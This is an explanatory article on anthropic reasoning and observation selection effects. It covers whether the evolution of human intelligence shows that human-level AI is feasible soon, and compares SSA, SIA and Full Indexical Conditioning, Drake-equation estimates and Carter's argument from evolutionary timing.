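# Observation selection effects in estimating how rare human-level intelligence is and how soon AI will reach it

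## The argument from human evolution to artificial intelligence, and the selection effect in it

As far as we know, human-level intelligence has evolved only once. Writers on evolution and on artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to infer from this single case how often planets with life produce such intelligence and how hard it will be for engineers to build. Both inferences are subject to an observation selection effect, a bias that arises when evidence is available only where an observer exists to see it. Human-level intelligence had to evolve on Earth for anyone here to estimate how likely that was.

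The study of these biases is called anthropic reasoning. In cosmology it bears on why the constants of physics permit life, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) tried to develop a general method for it in *Anthropic Bias*. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Carl Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines an argument that several philosophers and technologists had used to support the claim that human-level AI is feasible within this century. They argued that evolution produced intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, can probably produce it too, and before long.

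### The argument in Moravec and Chalmers

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1976) argued that if something has evolved, designing an equally good one cannot be impossibly difficult. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, and once people had engines with enough power for their weight, they far surpassed the animals within a few decades. On this view, AI in the 1970s still lacked computing power, as flight had once lacked a suitable engine. Moravec estimated that the computers of the day were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system at the tasks it is specially wired for, and he thought the electronics industry could close a millionfold gap in ten years.

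Moravec's ten-year forecast came from trends in electronics, with no support from biology, and he later pushed it back. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that in 1974 he had expected enough computing power in about ten years, given an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. By the end of the 1970s his estimate was twenty years, and by the mid-1980s he expected a $10,000 computer with the power of a brain by about 2020 or 2030. He could revise these dates and still believe that evolution had shown human-level AI to be possible, because that belief never implied a date.

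*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a set of sceptical notes on a closely related Moravec paper, warned that even a billion times the processing power would guarantee nothing if the current ideas in AI were inadequate. The notes also rejected the inference that machines should use neural nets because animals have them, since evolution could not reach some possible designs. This second objection doesn't weaken Moravec's general case, because engineers have more ways to succeed if they can reach designs that evolution cannot.

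The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduced the argument to two premises. The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and the second is that if evolution produced it, people can produce human-level AI before long. It follows that people will produce it before long, unless a disaster, a lack of interest or active prevention stops them. Chalmers defined "before long" as within centuries. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

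Chalmers also listed ways to resist the argument. Evolution might have needed a history too complex for anyone to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. To meet such objections, he reworded the premise to say that evolution produced human-level intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". Anyone who thinks that this took extraordinary luck must now deny the premise, which Chalmers considered plausible. But defending the premise still requires showing that evolution did not need extraordinary luck, and the fact that evolution succeeded may not help to show this.

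In the slides for the talk *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman argues that if evolution can produce a feature, its record sets an upper bound on how difficult the feature is, and people who search intelligently should find the task a good deal easier than the bound suggests. Shulman reasons that evolution has large populations and many generations, and explores improvements close to what already exists through random mutation, while human engineers have less time and fewer resources but have theory and can plan. Engineers have managed fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, all of which are relatively hard for evolution. Shulman allows that the speed-up may vary from problem to problem.

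### Two versions, premise by premise

Human intelligence evolved, so an evolutionary process can produce intelligence, but engineers may not need to use one, and other methods may be easier. Shulman and Bostrom therefore distinguish between an argument that assumes engineers will copy evolution's method and one that does not.

They call the more general one the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
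2. If evolution produced it, then it is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes to produce.
3. If it is non-hard for evolutionary processes, then human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably build it before too long.
5. So engineers will build human-level machine intelligence before too long.

This amounts to the claim that some possible algorithms would give human-level intelligence on hardware people could build, and that finding one of them is not too hard. How hard it is depends on facts nobody knows, such as whether small improvements tend to lead towards such algorithms or into dead ends.

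Shulman and Bostrom accept that human intelligence evolved, and they are willing to grant that engineers will soon do what is not extremely difficult for them. They are more troubled by the inference that, because evolution produced human intelligence, engineers would not find it extremely difficult to produce. A defender might support this inference with confidence in human problem-solving, or in AI researchers particularly, but evidence for that confidence has to come from outside the evolutionary argument. Too much confidence also makes the argument unnecessary, since someone who expects AI researchers to solve even problems that are extremely difficult for blind evolution has no need to mention evolution. The argument is useful only to someone with moderate confidence, who thinks that engineers can match evolution on problems that were not extremely difficult for it and is unsure about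 the rest.

The other version is the argument from evolutionary algorithms, such as genetic algorithms, which generate many variants of a candidate solution, score them, and breed the next round from the best. The argument starts from the same two premises, that evolution produced human intelligence and that producing it was therefore non-hard. The added premise is that computers will soon be fast enough to carry out, on a human timescale, as much selection as occurred in human evolution. People could then obtain human-level intelligence by running the process again, without understanding how the result works. Shulman and Bostrom doubt the added premise, based on their own estimate of the computing power required.

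Both arguments depend on the claim that intelligence was not hard to evolve. Suppose that evolution produces human-level intelligence on one planet in a million, and Earth was the one. Then Earth's history sets no useful bound on the difficulty of the problem, since the same process with the same resources nearly always fails. An engineer who faithfully simulated that process on a computer would most likely get animals without human-level intelligence, and would need about a million simulations to expect one success.

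### Hard and Non-hard Intelligence

Shulman and Bostrom test the claim with two hypotheses. Under Non-hard Intelligence, many simple algorithms for intelligence exist and are easy to discover. A smooth path of small improvements leads from the most primitive nervous systems to brains capable of human-level thought, and most planets with life develop human-level intelligence. Under Hard Intelligence, workable algorithms are rare and no smooth path leads to them. Evolution needs extraordinary luck to produce human-level intelligence, which develops on only one in 10^1000 planets with life.

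No count from the history of life comes near that number. Shulman and Bostrom cite Eric Baum's very rough estimate that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever existed on Earth. The two hypotheses differ so much that one might expect evidence to distinguish them easily, and the most obvious evidence is that intelligence did evolve here.

Yet people would find that intelligence had evolved on their planet under either hypothesis. Civilisations are common under Non-hard Intelligence and extremely rare under Hard Intelligence, but in both cases each one traces its ancestry to a planet where evolution succeeded. Under Hard Intelligence, evolution fails on roughly 10^1000 planets for every one where it succeeds, but nobody exists on the failed planets to observe this.

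Bostrom introduces the problem with an example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington. A man catches a hundred fish, all longer than six inches, and wonders whether the pond holds any smaller ones. If his net cannot catch small fish, the catch is not evidence either way. The equipment causes the bias in this example, whereas an observation selection effect arises because someone must exist to build the equipment and make the observation.

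More observations of the same kind would not help either. Bostrom imagines that people could contact every other intelligent species in the cosmos by telepathy and ask whether intelligent life had evolved on its planet too. Every species answers yes. This gives perhaps billions of data points instead of one, but they are still uninformative because the survey reached only planets where the answer had to be yes. It would help only someone who knew both how many species had replied and how many planets there were, and so could work out the proportion. A long list of lucky circumstances in Earth's past is no better evidence that Earth is special. Anders Sandberg's notes *Observer selection effects* mention a stabilising moon and a giant planet that deflects comets, and point out that every intelligent species would find such coincidences in its own past.

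The inference works for sonar because observers can exist whether or not sonar evolves. Bats have sonar, and Shulman notes that an engineer can reasonably conclude from this that it is probably not absurdly hard to evolve, since we would not expect to find it on a planet if it were. Shulman and Bostrom give a numerical example. Suppose someone considers two hypotheses equally likely, that echolocation appears on 1% of planets with comparable observers and that it appears on all of them. Finding echolocation on Earth is a hundred times as probable under the second hypothesis, so that person should now consider the second a hundred times as likely as the first. The same calculation fails for human-level intelligence, because intelligence has evolved on 100% of planets with observers, however hard its evolution was.

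Bostrom states the proviso that intelligent life must have been likely to evolve somewhere on both hypotheses. If the odds are one in 10^1000 on each living planet, that takes a universe with something like 10^1000 such planets. The proviso holds easily in an infinite universe, which some cosmological theories describe. In a universe with far fewer living planets, Hard Intelligence would imply that there were probably no observers anywhere, so the existence of even one civilisation would be strong evidence against it.

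### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

A reasoner who knows that the evidence has passed through a filter still needs a rule to decide what to believe, one that says how to treat the fact "I exist, and I observe this" as evidence. Two rules dominate the literature, and they conflict.

The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) is the rule that you should reason as if you were randomly drawn from all actual observers in a set called your reference class. That set could include all intelligent beings, only humans, or only creatures with exactly your memories and observations. SSA does not specify which. In his talk, Shulman uses a variant that samples planets instead of people, treating Earth as a random pick from the planets that have civilisations, whereas the naive reasoner treats Earth as a random pick from all planets.

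The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) is the rule that, other things equal, your existence is a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Shulman and Bostrom add this rule to SSA and use "SIA" as shorthand for the two together, which is what "SIA" means from here on.

Their thought experiment God's Coin Toss illustrates the disagreement. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, each alone in a room, with the rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people, each alone in a room, with the rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Nobody can see or communicate with the other rooms. You know all this and wake up in one of the rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads? How likely is it once you learn that your room is one of the first ten?

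Take SSA first, with everyone in the rooms as the reference class. Before you see your room number, you know only that you are in a room. That is true of every member of the class on heads and of every member on tails, so it favours neither, and the probability of heads stays at 1/2. Then you learn that your number is between 1 and 10. On heads this was certain. On tails it was true of only ten people in a thousand, so a random draw had a chance of 1/100 of turning out this way. By Bayes' rule, the probability of heads is now

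(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/100) = 100/101,

or about 99%.

SIA gives different answers at both stages. Before you see the number, a thousand people are in your situation on tails and only ten on heads. SIA weights each outcome by that count, so tails is a hundred times as likely as heads, with a probability of 100/101. Finding that you are in one of the first ten rooms multiplies the odds of tails by the same factor of 1/100 as before, which now makes heads and tails equally likely. Counting the people in those rooms gives the same result, because exactly ten people occupy rooms 1 to 10 whichever way the coin fell.

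So someone who accepts SSA starts undecided and ends nearly sure of heads, while someone who accepts SIA starts nearly sure of tails and ends undecided. They agree about the coin, the rooms and how to update, but disagree about whether your existence is already evidence about the coin before you look at anything.

The answer under SSA also depends on the choice of reference class. Shulman and Bostrom note that if the class contains only people who have discovered that they are in the first ten rooms, the discovery changes nothing and the probability of heads stays at 1/2. A wider class can also change the answer. If it includes ninety onlookers who stand in a corridor whether the coin lands heads or tails, then on heads 10 of the 100 members are in rooms, and on tails 1,000 of the 1,090 are. Being in a room then favours tails by about nine to one under SSA, whereas without the onlookers it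 favoured neither side.

SIA avoids this problem, provided that the reference class includes everyone whose situation is indistinguishable from yours. If the class also includes the onlookers, SIA weights tails against heads by their total numbers of observers, 1,090 to 100, and then multiplies each weight by the fraction of those observers who are in a room. This gives 1,000 to 10, the same hundred to one as before. In practice, you can skip the reference class when using SIA. You can instead assign each possible world its ordinary probability, multiply by the number of observers in it whose situation is subjectively indistinguishable from yours, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.

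The evolutionary problem has the same structure. In a universe of a given size, Hard Intelligence corresponds to heads, with few observers, and Non-hard Intelligence corresponds to tails, with a great many. Facts about Earth beyond the existence of its observers, such as when intelligence appeared here, correspond to the room number.

### Rarity in evolution and difficulty for engineers

The evolutionary argument uses an estimate of how rarely human-level intelligence evolves on planets as evidence about how soon engineers will reach it with their tools. Shulman and Bostrom's pair of hypotheses can make the two look more closely linked than they are, because each hypothesis joins a claim about algorithms to a claim about how many planets evolve such intelligence.

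Human-level intelligence could evolve rarely and still be easy for engineers to build. Shulman and Bostrom observe that natural selection is not directed toward intelligence and often works against it. Better brains can use more energy and slow an animal's growth, and where most creatures die young, they have little time to benefit from learning. Human-level minds might then be rare across the universe even if the algorithms behind them are easy to find. Or the rare event might lie in some part of the process that engineers can skip. They do not have to invent multicellular bodies because they already have computers, and they do not need the chemistry by which cells obtain energy because computers run on electricity.

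Chalmers also gives a separate argument for AI, from brain emulation, that does not depend on how likely intelligence was to evolve. If the brain is a machine, people may eventually simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. This might be very difficult, but the difficulty would lie in measuring and simulating an organ that already exists, so it would be the same whether such an organ evolved on one planet in ten or one in 10^1000.

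An event can be non-hard in Shulman and Bostrom's sense and still be slow. Under their definition, it only has to happen eventually on most planets with life, and human-level intelligence took about four billion years to evolve on Earth. Even someone certain of Non-hard Intelligence would still need to estimate how much of evolution's work engineers can avoid, and how quickly they can do the rest, before putting a date on human-level AI.

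## What our existence alone says about how rare intelligence is

The simplest estimate of how common intelligence is relies on the Copernican principle, also called the principle of mediocrity. This is the assumption that our place, time or planet is typical of some larger set unless there is evidence otherwise. Earth produced intelligent life, and nobody has shown that it is unusual among planets of its kind. On this argument, intelligence is probably common on such planets, and we can estimate the number of civilisations by counting those planets.

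### A mediocrity estimate for the Galaxy

Westby and Conselice (2020), in *The Astrobiological Copernican Weak and Strong Limits for Intelligent Life*, made such a count for the Milky Way. The traditional tool for this is the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake proposed in the 1960s. It multiplies the rate at which stars form by a series of fractions and by the length of time a civilisation sends out detectable signals. Telescope observations have narrowed down the astronomical fractions, such as the share of stars that have planets, but nobody has measured the biological ones, such as the share of habitable planets on which life begins and the share of those on which it becomes intelligent.

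Westby and Conselice avoid the biological fractions by assuming that every suitable planet develops a communicating civilisation once it has been habitable for about five billion years, as Earth did. They argue that there is no evidence that Earth is a special case, and that the assumption would fit with convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve similar traits. They concede that extrapolating from a single case "would seem to push the integrity of logic to its limits".

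The strictest version of the estimate assumes that civilisations exist only around stars that are between 4.5 and 5.5 billion years old and have at least as large a share of heavy elements as the Sun. Of the Galaxy's 250 billion stars, about 1.5% are the right age, and about half of those have enough heavy elements. About 19% of the remainder have a rocky planet in the habitable zone, the range of distances from a star at which temperatures suit life like ours. That leaves roughly 355 million planets. If each has a civilisation for 100 years during a window of a billion years, then one in ten million has a civilisation now, which makes 36 in the Galaxy. A looser version includes any star older than five billion years with at least a tenth of the Sun's share of heavy elements, and gives 928 civilisations. The nearest civilisation would be at most about 17,000 light-years away in the strict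 version and about 3,300 in the loose one.

Westby and Conselice present both figures as minimums, because people have already been sending radio signals for about a century and other civilisations may last longer. They also call their results upper limits in some ways, since a planet that looks suitable may never develop a civilisation. The figures could therefore be too low or too high, depending on which assumption fails, so they aren't bounds in either direction.

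Uncertainty in the astronomy puts the strict estimate anywhere from 4 to 211 civilisations in the Galaxy, a factor of about fifty. The biological assumption matters far more. The figure of 36 assumes that every suitable planet develops a civilisation, and the only support for that is the case of Earth. If a suitable planet develops one with probability p, the estimate becomes 36 times p. With p at one in a million, the expected number of civilisations is 0.000036, and under Hard Intelligence it is smaller by almost another thousand orders of magnitude.

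### Planets in general and planets with observers

The mediocrity argument treats Earth as a random pick from all suitable planets. If someone had picked Earth that way, the probability of finding intelligence on it would equal the fraction of suitable planets that develop intelligence. Finding it would then favor the hypothesis that all suitable planets develop intelligence over the hypothesis that one in a million does, by a factor of a million.

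Because of the selection effect, we can assume only that Earth is typical of planets with observers, and intelligence has evolved on all of those.

Typicality is still informative about traits that observers don't need. Echolocation is one such trait, so Shulman and Bostrom could treat its presence on Earth as evidence that it evolves easily. But this is evidence only about how often echolocation evolves on planets that already have whatever observers need. Bats need nervous systems to echolocate, and if nervous systems were extremely unlikely to evolve, echolocation could be common on planets with observers and very rare elsewhere. Shulman and Bostrom list other things whose rarity the selection effect might hide, including the origin of life, complex cells, the layout of the Solar System and the laws of physics.

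So the mediocrity argument fails as it stands. Our existence may still be evidence about how rare intelligence is, depending on which rule we use to reason from the fact that we exist.

### Existence as neutral evidence

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), with all evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, our existence does not change the odds between Hard and Non-hard Intelligence, because under either hypothesis every member of that class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved.

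Here SSA only removes one reason for rejecting Hard Intelligence. It does not support the hypothesis, though this reasoning is sometimes mistaken for an argument that intelligence is rare. Any further evidence has to come from other facts about Earth.

The neutral verdict also depends on who belongs to the reference class. Suppose a thousand planets have life, each with a million animals that never reach human-level intelligence. On one hypothesis, every planet also has a million intelligent beings. On the other, only one planet does. If the class includes the animals, a random member is intelligent with a probability of 1/2 on the first hypothesis and about 1/1,000 on the second, so finding yourself intelligent favours the first by about 500 to one. Someone who limits the class to intelligent beings can reply that you could never have been an animal unable to wonder about its origins. That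 may be right, but it is an extra assumption, because SSA doesn't specify the reference class.

### The Self-Indication Assumption and its costs

The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) gives a very different answer, because it weights each hypothesis by the number of observers whose situation is indistinguishable from ours. In a universe of a given size, Non-hard Intelligence implies about 10^1000 times as many planets with such observers as Hard Intelligence does. Under SIA, someone who started out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should therefore consider Non-hard Intelligence about 10^1000 times as likely as Hard Intelligence.

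Under SIA, hardly any other evidence could outweigh our existence. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that everything else we know favours Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one. Someone who accepts SIA would still put the odds against it at 10^976 to one, and should gladly bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is false.

However, SIA doesn't favour the hypothesis that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. It counts only observers who share our evidence, which includes the fact that intelligence appeared about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed. If intelligence usually evolved within a few hundred million years, there would be more civilisations in total but fewer that arose as late as ours.

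A simple model gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose intelligence has the same chance of appearing in every year, with an average wait of T. The share of planets on which it first appears around time t is then proportional to

(1/T) × e^(−t/T),

which is largest when T equals t, or 4.5 billion years. If the average wait is ten times shorter than that, observers who arise when we did are about 800 times rarer. If it is ten times longer, they are only about four times rarer. Shulman and Bostrom reach a similar conclusion without the model. They suggest that SIA favours an intermediate difficulty, at which intelligence typically takes several billion years and evolves on many planets with life but not on all. That rules out very easy evolution and leaves Hard Intelligence as improbable as before. The absence of visible aliens also matters, though SIA tends to explain it by barriers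 that come after intelligence has evolved.

It is hard to accept that anyone could learn so much about biology without studying it. The standard objection is Bostrom's thought experiment of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the possible theories of the universe down to two, which are equally plausible except that one implies a trillion times as many observers. They are about to run an experiment to decide between them, but the philosopher tells them it is unnecessary because SIA already makes the theory with more observers a trillion times as likely. Using SIA to dismiss Hard Intelligence applies the same reasoning to a much larger ratio of observers.

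SIA also has trouble with infinity. Shulman and Bostrom point out that, under SIA, anyone who gives even the slightest probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must be certain that we live in one. A commenter on a LessWrong post about their paper replied that the problem comes from assigning probabilities to infinite populations so casually, not from SIA. But infinity causes a problem for the argument about evolution too. In an infinite universe with enough variety, infinitely many observers like us exist under both Hard and Non-hard Intelligence, so simply counting them favours neither. Comparing the two requires a rule for weighting infinitely many observers, which cosmologists call a measure. The factor of 10^1000 returns if the measure depends on how densely observers are spread through space, but SIA doesn't supply that measure.

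The last difficulty is that we might be simulated. Advanced civilisations might run computer simulations of people with exactly our experiences, and these simulated people might vastly outnumber people like us on real planets. SIA multiplies even a small probability of this by the enormous number of simulated people, which makes it almost certain that we are simulated. Earth's apparent history would then no longer be direct evidence of how evolution went on a real planet.

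Shulman and Bostrom infer that intelligence would have to evolve often enough for civilisations to take over most of the resources suitable for computing, because that would bring the number of simulated people close to its maximum. Evolving more often would hardly increase that number, so intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but nowhere near as rare as Hard Intelligence implies. They add that the same reasoning would directly favour the feasibility of AI, since advanced AI would make large simulated populations easier to produce.

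None of these objections shows that SIA is inconsistent, and Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that its defenders may accept all the consequences. Those defenders would be nearly certain that intelligence was not hard to evolve. Anyone who thinks such a claim should depend on evidence about evolution has a reason to look for another rule.

### Full Indexical Conditioning

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, try to treat our existence as evidence without the bias towards large populations. They start from Full Non-Indexical Conditioning (FNC), which the statistician Radford Neal proposed in 2006. In FNC, you use all your evidence, including every memory, but treat it only as the fact that someone with those memories exists somewhere, leaving out the "indexical" fact that this person is you.

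Suppose the reasoner is Alice, and any given observer has a tiny chance ε of having exactly her memories. If the universe contains M observers, the probability that Alice exists is about M × ε, so FNC favours large populations much as SIA does. In an example from Brewer and colleagues, Alice has no idea how often life begins on suitable planets or how often it leads to observers. For each of the two probabilities, she considers every power of ten equally likely over a very wide range. Under FNC, her existence should make her 99.9% confident that life begins on more than one suitable planet in a thousand. She could reach this conclusion without knowing any biology or astronomy.

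Brewer and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that Alice is the one selected from all the observers in the universe. They call the result Full Indexical Conditioning (FIC). The selection has a probability of 1/M, so if there is at least one observer, the probability of both conditions is

(M × ε) × (1/M) = ε.

The number of observers cancels out. If there are no observers, the probability is zero. All that remains is ε times the probability that there is at least one observer anywhere. For a universe with N suitable sites, each with an independent chance p of producing observers, the likelihood is therefore proportional to

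1 − (1 − p)^N.

They compare this to running a simulated universe that may or may not produce beings. If it does, the program picks one at random and prints its details. A user who gets a printout learns that the simulation produced at least one being, but the printout would be just as likely with one being as with ten billion.

The table shows this calculation for a million sites, the number Brewer and colleagues use for illustration, and compares it with FNC. The FNC column gives the likelihood relative to the case where every site produces observers.

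| Chance of observers per site (p) | Expected sites with observers | Likelihood under FIC | Relative likelihood under FNC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.99995 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 0.63 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 0.095 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 in 1 billion |

As p falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, the likelihood drops by about a third under FIC but by a factor of a thousand under FNC. FIC counts strongly against a hypothesis only when p is well below 1/N, because then there would probably be no observers at all.

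The threshold falls as the number of sites grows. The true number of sites is probably far larger than a million, and nobody knows how much of the universe lies beyond the part we can see. In a universe with 10^22 sites, Hard Intelligence would have a likelihood of about 10^−978 and would be as good as refuted. In a universe with 10^1003 sites, its likelihood would be almost one. FIC thus formalizes Bostrom's proviso that intelligence must have been likely to evolve somewhere. It rules out a small p only when there are too few sites.

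FIC also makes clear that SSA includes only the selection step, so anyone who uses SSA must already have taken their own existence into account when assigning prior probabilities. If Alice forgets to do this, she can apply SSA and still keep a hypothesis on which almost certainly nobody would exist to consider it.

Brewer and colleagues also argue that the choice of reference class does not affect the conclusions, provided the class is large enough for the question. I would not rely on this claim when estimating how often life leads to intelligence.

 

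The formula uses conscious observers as the reference class. If the class also includes animals, as in the example of the thousand planets, the likelihood is roughly proportional to the fraction of planets with life that develop intelligence, and our existence is again evidence that intelligence is common. FIC, like SSA, is therefore nearly neutral only if the class excludes those animals.

### Whitmire's objection from old evidence

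The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that life on Earth is no evidence about how easily life begins, since we would find life here in any case. In Bayesian terms, the observation has a probability of one whether abiogenesis, the origin of life from non-living matter, is easy or hard. In *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025), Whitmire develops an objection he first published in 2023. He argues that Carter gives the observation a probability of one only because we already know it to be true, a mistake philosophers of science call the problem of old evidence.

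Whitmire illustrates this with a coin that has landed heads three times. To judge whether the coin is fair, we ask how probable three heads were before the tosses, even though we know the result. That probability is 1/8 for a fair coin and higher for one weighted towards heads. Whitmire says we should likewise ask how probable life on Earth was before it began. Earth was then no different from other lifeless planets of its kind, so we can treat it as typical of them.

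Whitmire argues that the time abiogenesis takes depends on chemistry, while the time a planet stays habitable depends mainly on its star, so the two are unlikely to be similar in length. As a rough check, he compared the half-lives of about 3,000 radioactive nuclides with Earth's orbital period of one year, and found only 38 between a tenth of a year and ten years. Abiogenesis should therefore take either much less time than is available or much more. In the first case life on Earth was almost certain in advance, and in the second it had a probability below 1/10. Someone who considers the two cases equally likely before taking our existence into account should end up at least 91% confident that abiogenesis is easy.

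Whitmire is right that evidence can count even when we have always known it, but Carter's argument depends on how the evidence reaches us, not on how long we have had it. If a thousand people each toss a coin three times, and only those who get three heads may write to you, a letter reporting three heads is almost no evidence about whether the coins are fair. This remains true if you evaluate the letter's probability before anyone tosses a coin, as Whitmire recommends, because with a thousand people such a letter is practically certain to arrive.

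Whitmire's closest analogy is your own conception. Suppose a couple has an 85% chance of conceiving in a year without contraception and a 1% chance with it. If you start with even odds that your parents used contraception, your existence makes it about 99% likely that they did not. This inference is sound, but SSA supports it too, because couples of both kinds exist in the same world. If the two kinds are equally numerous, couples who use no contraception have about 99% of the children.

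Whitmire assumes that the difficulty of abiogenesis doesn't vary from planet to planet in this way, and that it is either easy on Earth-like planets in general or hard on all of them. In his matching second version of the analogy, you wonder whether human conception is easy in general. With enough couples, somebody will exist to wonder about this whether conception is easy or hard. SSA and SIA disagree about whether that person's existence is evidence that conception is easy.

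Whitmire omits a selection step that Brewer and colleagues include in their equations, though they do not discuss him. In those equations, the probability that observers arise on one particular planet is proportional to p. If Alice also accounts for being selected from all observers everywhere, p drops out as long as there are enough sites. Whitmire includes the probability that observers arise but not the selection, so his calculation behaves like FNC or SIA. With a probability of 10^−1000 in place of his 1/10, it would favour easy evolution by the same factor of 10^1000. Whitmire mentions SIA only as a possible further argument, and calls it controversial.

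Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, accept Whitmire's objection but reach a much weaker conclusion than Whitmire's, because they ask about any planet rather than Earth in particular. They use the same expression, 1 − (1 − p)^N, to calculate the probability that at least one communicating civilisation exists in the observable universe. This is approximately 1 − e^(−n), where n is the expected number of civilisations. The probability falls below 5% when n is less than 0.051, so they reject smaller values with 95% confidence. The corresponding limit for our Galaxy alone is only 8 × 10^−13 expected civilisations.

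Baak and Snoek also calculate that if n is 1, there is a 42% chance that another civilisation exists in the observable universe, given that ours does. When they apply their limit to a wide range of estimates based on work by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, the share with n above 1 rises from 74% to 97.6%. The second result depends heavily on the starting range. Both results assume that the observable universe is the right region to count. If the universe contains a vast number of regions of that size, observers will find themselves in the regions that happened to produce them, and n could be far below 0.051 in each. Baak and Snoek acknowledge that it is still disputed whether the old-evidence argument applies to our own existence.

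### The Sun as a check on typicality

It makes more sense to ask whether we are typical in the type of star we orbit, because observers might have evolved around other types. The Sun is a G-type star. Shulman and Bostrom cite a count in which G-type stars make up 7.6% of main-sequence stars (ordinary stars that burn hydrogen), while small, dim M-dwarfs, or red dwarfs, make up 76%. Under Westby and Conselice's assumptions, most civilisations orbit M-dwarfs, which would make us an exception.

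By itself, the fact that we orbit a star larger than an M-dwarf is only mildly surprising. In Westby and Conselice's tally, M-dwarfs have about 73% of the planets in habitable zones, so about one observer in four would orbit a larger star if all these planets were equally likely to produce observers. Our position is more surprising if we also count future observers, because smaller stars last longer. By the formula Westby and Conselice use, a star with a fifth of the Sun's mass burns for about 350 billion years, compared with 10 billion for the Sun. Brewer and colleagues credit David Kipping with a formal version of the argument that includes this future time.

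Under FIC, as under SSA, the likelihood is the share of all observers who orbit G-type stars. Suppose Alice compares only G-type stars and M-dwarfs, and considers every possible division of observers between them equally likely. She then starts with a 50% chance that G-type stars have the majority, and learning that she orbits one raises this to 75%. An observer orbiting an M-dwarf would reach the opposite conclusion by the same reasoning, so one of the two would be misled. Brewer and colleagues regard this as an ordinary statistical risk, since any method can go wrong with an unrepresentative sample.

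They conclude that M-dwarfs probably don't host a large majority of observers, though M-dwarfs could host about as many as G-type stars. The likelihood concerns individuals, so G-type stars might have larger populations without having more civilisations. Most observers near M-dwarfs could also still be in the future, because we can infer when they live from our own date only if we have reason to think that life around both types of star follows a similar schedule.

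Westby and Conselice face a similar puzzle about why we appeared so late. Star formation peaked about ten billion years ago, so on their assumptions civilisations were most numerous about five billion years ago, around the time the Sun formed. They suggest that our timing might be typical if civilisations need heavy elements, which are more abundant in stars that formed later.

The type of star we orbit does bear on the estimate. If M-dwarfs produced no civilisations, the 36 in the strict version would fall to about ten. But the star's type is not evidence about p, the chance that a suitable planet develops intelligence. If p were a million times smaller around both types of star, the expected number of observers around each would fall by the same factor, and an observer would be just as likely to orbit a G-type star.

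## Improbable steps and the time left on Earth

Every observer finds that intelligence evolved on their planet, but it need not have evolved late. On Earth, it could have appeared when the planet was a billion years old, or it could still be in the future. The date it appeared is therefore evidence even under SSA.

### Carter's three cases

Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, compared three lengths of time. The first is the roughly 4 billion years evolution on Earth took to produce a scientific civilisation. The second is how long the Sun can keep Earth habitable, which is about 10 billion years if the planet stays habitable for as long as the Sun burns hydrogen in its core. The third is the intrinsic time, the average time evolution would need to produce such a civilisation on a planet like Earth if nothing cut the process short. Nobody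 knows how long the intrinsic time is.

The first two figures agree to within a factor of about two. Carter thought this agreement needed explaining, because evolution is slow due to the complexity of living things, stars last so long due to the weakness of gravity, and these two causes are not directly related. He considered three possibilities for the intrinsic time.

Carter compared the time evolution would typically need to produce intelligent observers, called the intrinsic time, with the window during which a planet stays habitable. If the intrinsic time is much shorter than the window, we should find ourselves on a young Earth. We don't, and Carter could think of no reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed. If the two are about equal, the date of our arrival is unsurprising, but the match between two unrelated processes is a coincidence. Carter set this case aside in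 advance as much less plausible than the others. If the intrinsic time is far longer than the window, evolution fails to produce observers on nearly every planet, and they exist only where it went unusually fast. They should still find that it used up a good part of the window, since planets where it went even faster are rarer still. Carter concluded that the intrinsic time is far longer than the window and that civilisations like ours are exceedingly rare.

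When Carter presented the argument, W. H. McCrea of the University of Sussex asked him about the role of the future cut-off, because it seemed almost as though evolution had to anticipate a catastrophe. Carter answered that the cut-off did not affect how we evolved. In an imaginary universe without cut-offs, civilisations would eventually become far more common, but most would arise much later than ours, and the cut-off only prevents those later ones from arising.

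The date is strong evidence against an easy start but only weak evidence against the middle case. The figures here again assume that intelligence has the same chance of appearing in every year, with a window of 5.6 billion years, which fits more recent estimates. Among planets where intelligence appears within the window, an arrival around 4.5 billion years is about 1,800 times less likely if the average wait is 450 million years than if it is far longer than the window. If the average wait is 4.5 billion years, the same arrival is only about 1.6 times less likely. Carter's case against the middle therefore depends almost entirely on his initial judgement that a coincidence was improbable.

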